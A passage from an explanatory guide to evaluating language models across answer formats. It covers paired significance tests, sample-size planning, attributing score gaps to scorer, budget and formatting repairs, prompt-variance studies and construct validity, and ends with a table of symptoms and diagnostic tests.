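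The approximate and exact formulas for a p-value can disagree when the evidence is weak, and a conclusion that changes with the formula needs more data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a comparison with p = 0.049 by the approximate formula and p = 0.054 by the exact one, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

A large accuracy gap can also be weak evidence if there are few items. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a worked example with 20 items, in which one method fixes eight of another's errors and introduces one new error. Accuracy rises by 35 points, but the exact test gives p = 0.04, which is much weaker evidence than in the 100-puzzle example.

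The number of test items should depend on the smallest accuracy gap that matters. If two formats disagree on a quarter of the items, a standard calculation shows that an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap requires about 52 items for a 19-point gap and about 780 for a 5-point gap. For a near tie, no realistic test is large enough. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* describes two models that disagreed on 241 items, with one ahead by a single item, and estimates that telling them apart would take about 2.4 million items.

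Some of the 25 disagreements might also have appeared between two runs in the same format, so the tester should run at least one format twice and count the disagreements between those runs. Verma used this kind of control to compare two programs that compute the same attention step. Switching programs changed the text of about half of Qwen3-8B's replies, whereas rerunning the same program changed less than 1 per cent.

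McNemar's test shows that accuracy differs between the formats, but not why. The move lists for the 22 puzzles that the model solved only by writing a program can help explain the difference. If the lists stop at the token limit, the model failed because it ran out of tokens. If they contain illegal moves, it failed because it made errors in carrying out the steps. The 15 puzzles that the model failed in both formats are more likely to reveal whether it lacks a method for solving them.

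### Dividing a gap into steps

If several faults affect a score, the tester can repair them one at a time. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| Condition | Accuracy | Gain in points | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict JSON | 55% | | |
| Fair rescoring of the same replies | 62% | 7 | 28% |
| Larger token budget | 68% | 6 | 24% |
| Formatting after the reasoning | 77% | 9 | 36% |
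| Free-form answer | 80% | 3 | 12% |

Each row keeps the repairs above it, and the free-form condition uses the same fair scorer and larger budget.

The first 7 points are entirely scoring error, since the model's replies didn't change. The next 6 come from the token limit. The 9 points from formatting the answer in a second call suggest that producing JSON interfered with the reasoning, although the second call could also have given the model a chance to correct its answer. A prose prompt that asks for the same content as the JSON would show how much of the interference comes from the notation. The last 3 points could come from errors in the conversion to JSON, or from chance. None of these steps explains the 20 per cent of questions that the model still gets wrong in free form.

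The shares depend on the order of the repairs. Some replies that finish only with the larger budget may also be in a form that the strict scorer rejects. Suppose the four combinations of scorer and budget come out like this:

| | Original budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scorer | 55% | 58% |
| Fair scorer | 62% | 68% |

If rescoring comes first, it adds 7 points and changing the budget adds another 6. If the budget change comes first, it adds only 3 points and rescoring adds 10. Both accounts are correct, because 3 of the points appear only when both repairs are made. Averaging over the two orders (the Shapley value) gives 8.5 points to rescoring and 4.5 to the budget change. The average is a fair convention, but it hides the interaction between the repairs.

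Publishing the results for every combination of repairs is better. The three repairs here make eight combinations, but the tester needs only four sets of replies, because both scorers can grade each set.

### Several prompts for each format

A difference in scores between one JSON prompt and one free-form prompt may only show that one of them was badly written, which was the core of the dispute between Tam's team and Kurt. To rule this out, the tester needs to test several wordings of each format.

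*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for this, using 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million model answers. For 25 of the tasks, it used large sets of machine-written paraphrases, most of them checked by one person. In 15 of those tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced mostly opposite model rankings. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28 per cent on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46 per cent. The BIG-bench tasks accepted only exact matches, so scoring error probably accounts for some of the variation.

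Mizrahi and colleagues recommend summarizing a model's scores across prompts in a way that suits the purpose. A developer who wants a model to work for many users needs its average score over the prompts. A company building a single product can choose its own prompt, so it should compare models by each one's score on its best prompt.

Testing every prompt on every item is expensive. PromptEval, a method that Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed, tests only a small, balanced selection of pairs and estimates the rest. Its simplest version is

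logit P(correct) = quality of the prompt − difficulty of the item

On MMLU, the method could estimate the spread of scores over 100 prompt templates using only as many evaluations as running two to four templates in full. The team reads the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as what an inexperienced user might get. Most models' scores varied across templates by around 10 points within a single subject but much less over the whole test.

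The simplest version of PromptEval does not model interactions between prompts and items. It can estimate how widely scores vary, but it assumes that no prompt is especially bad for hard questions, an assumption that a study of format effects needs to test.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, includes such interactions and calculates how best to spend a fixed number of model calls. With N items and V prompts, and leaving out the other sources of error, the variance of the average score is

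item variance / N + prompt variance / V + interaction variance / (N × V)

Adding items doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompt. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 40 points across items and 3 points across prompts, with no interaction between the two. Running one prompt on 1,600 items gives a standard error of about 3.2 points. Running four prompts on the same set of 400 items takes the same number of calls and gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

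The best division varies from test to test. In Messing's MMLU data, four prompts scored between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent, and prompts contributed only 2.7 per cent of the variance of the average, while questions contributed about 80 per cent. Brittlebench's much larger shares for prompts refer to the variance of single answers rather than of an average. On a safety test marked by language models, the choice of judge was the largest source of variance, at 44 per cent. Messing therefore recommends a small crossed pilot to find the main sources of variation.

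The choice of variants also determines what the spread between their scores means. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small open models on five variants of each question, but excluded the output-format change from its spread because one large effect came from the scoring software. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) has 315 families of five prompts, and kept a new variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it. The set is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but its average doesn't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use.

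*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) points out that artificial prompt variants are not a sample of what people actually type. It also warns against reporting the best prompt's score on the questions used to choose it. If ten prompts all had a true accuracy of 70 per cent and each ran on its own 100 questions, the best would score about 77 per cent by luck. The tester should choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

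For each format, a report should give the average score, the lowest and highest scores, and the number of prompts and items. A single score is enough only if the spread is too small to affect the conclusion.

### When a new format is a new task

Changing the representation can also change the ability a test measures. In *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, models that scored above 94 per cent on multiple-choice questions could score below 25 per cent when they had to supply missing words, and below 10 per cent when they had to find errors in a text. Recognising the right answer in a list is easier than recalling it, for people as well as models. The gap therefore reflects a difference in the abilities tested rather than a format penalty in the usual sense, so neither score is the "true" one.

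Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* lists two problems from test theory among the main threats to AI evaluation, and a format can cause either one. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something outside the intended ability affects the score, as when a missing bracket makes a correct answer fail. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out part of the ability. Asking for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi avoids the first problem if the test is meant to measure whether a model can find the method, but creates the second if it is meant to measure whether the model can carry out the steps.

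Messing treats prompts as interchangeable only when they share the same task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring, and treats a change in output format or reasoning mode as a separate factor. Averaging a score for listing moves with a score for writing a program would produce a number that measures neither ability.

With results from enough language models, a tester can check whether two formats measure the same ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for pairs of benchmarks. It fits one statistical model in which a single ability explains the answers to both benchmarks, and another with a separate ability for each, then compares how well they predict which answers are correct. If the second predicts no better, a single ability is enough to explain the answers to both. The same comparison would work for two formats of the same puzzle, but if it found two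 abilities, it couldn't show which one is reasoning.

Another method measures several abilities in several formats. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) adapts it from psychology, where it is called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Suppose many models take tests of planning and arithmetic, each in JSON and in free text. If the two planning scores agree closely, they probably reflect planning ability. If a model's JSON planning score instead resembles its JSON arithmetic score, both may mostly measure how well it handles JSON.

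When two formats differ in many ways, testing intermediate versions makes a sudden change in the score easier to explain, because each version changes less than the full switch does. For example, a tester comparing a move list with a program could add a list in a shorter notation, single moves from given positions, and a program that the model has to execute itself.

### Symptoms, causes and deciding tests

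| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Many replies end at the token limit | Budget too small | Rerun those items with a higher limit |
| The score is far below a known result for the same model | Wrong setting or faulty scorer | Compare the settings and read the replies |
| Rejected replies contain correct answers | Scorer too strict | Rescore the same replies with a second method |
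| The format loses the same share of correct answers at every difficulty | Scorer or notation | Run known solutions through the scorer, then change only the notation |
| The loss grows with difficulty, without truncation | Formatting competes with reasoning, or errors compound | Format after the reasoning, and measure errors per step |
| The model describes the method and then stops | Reluctance to write a long answer | Ask for short pieces from correct positions |
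| The program is right but the move list is wrong | Unreliable execution | Supply the method and vary only the number of steps |
| Familiar rules succeed, but altered rules of equal length fail | Recall of a known solution | Try several newly invented rules |
| One wording scores much lower than the others | Misleading prompt or a reply style the scorer misses | Read the replies, then rescore them by hand |
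| Two runs of the same prompt differ as much as two formats | Random variation | Repeat both formats and use more items |
| Every format fails, even on small items with ample budget | Missing ability | Give a hint or fine-tune the model, then test new items |
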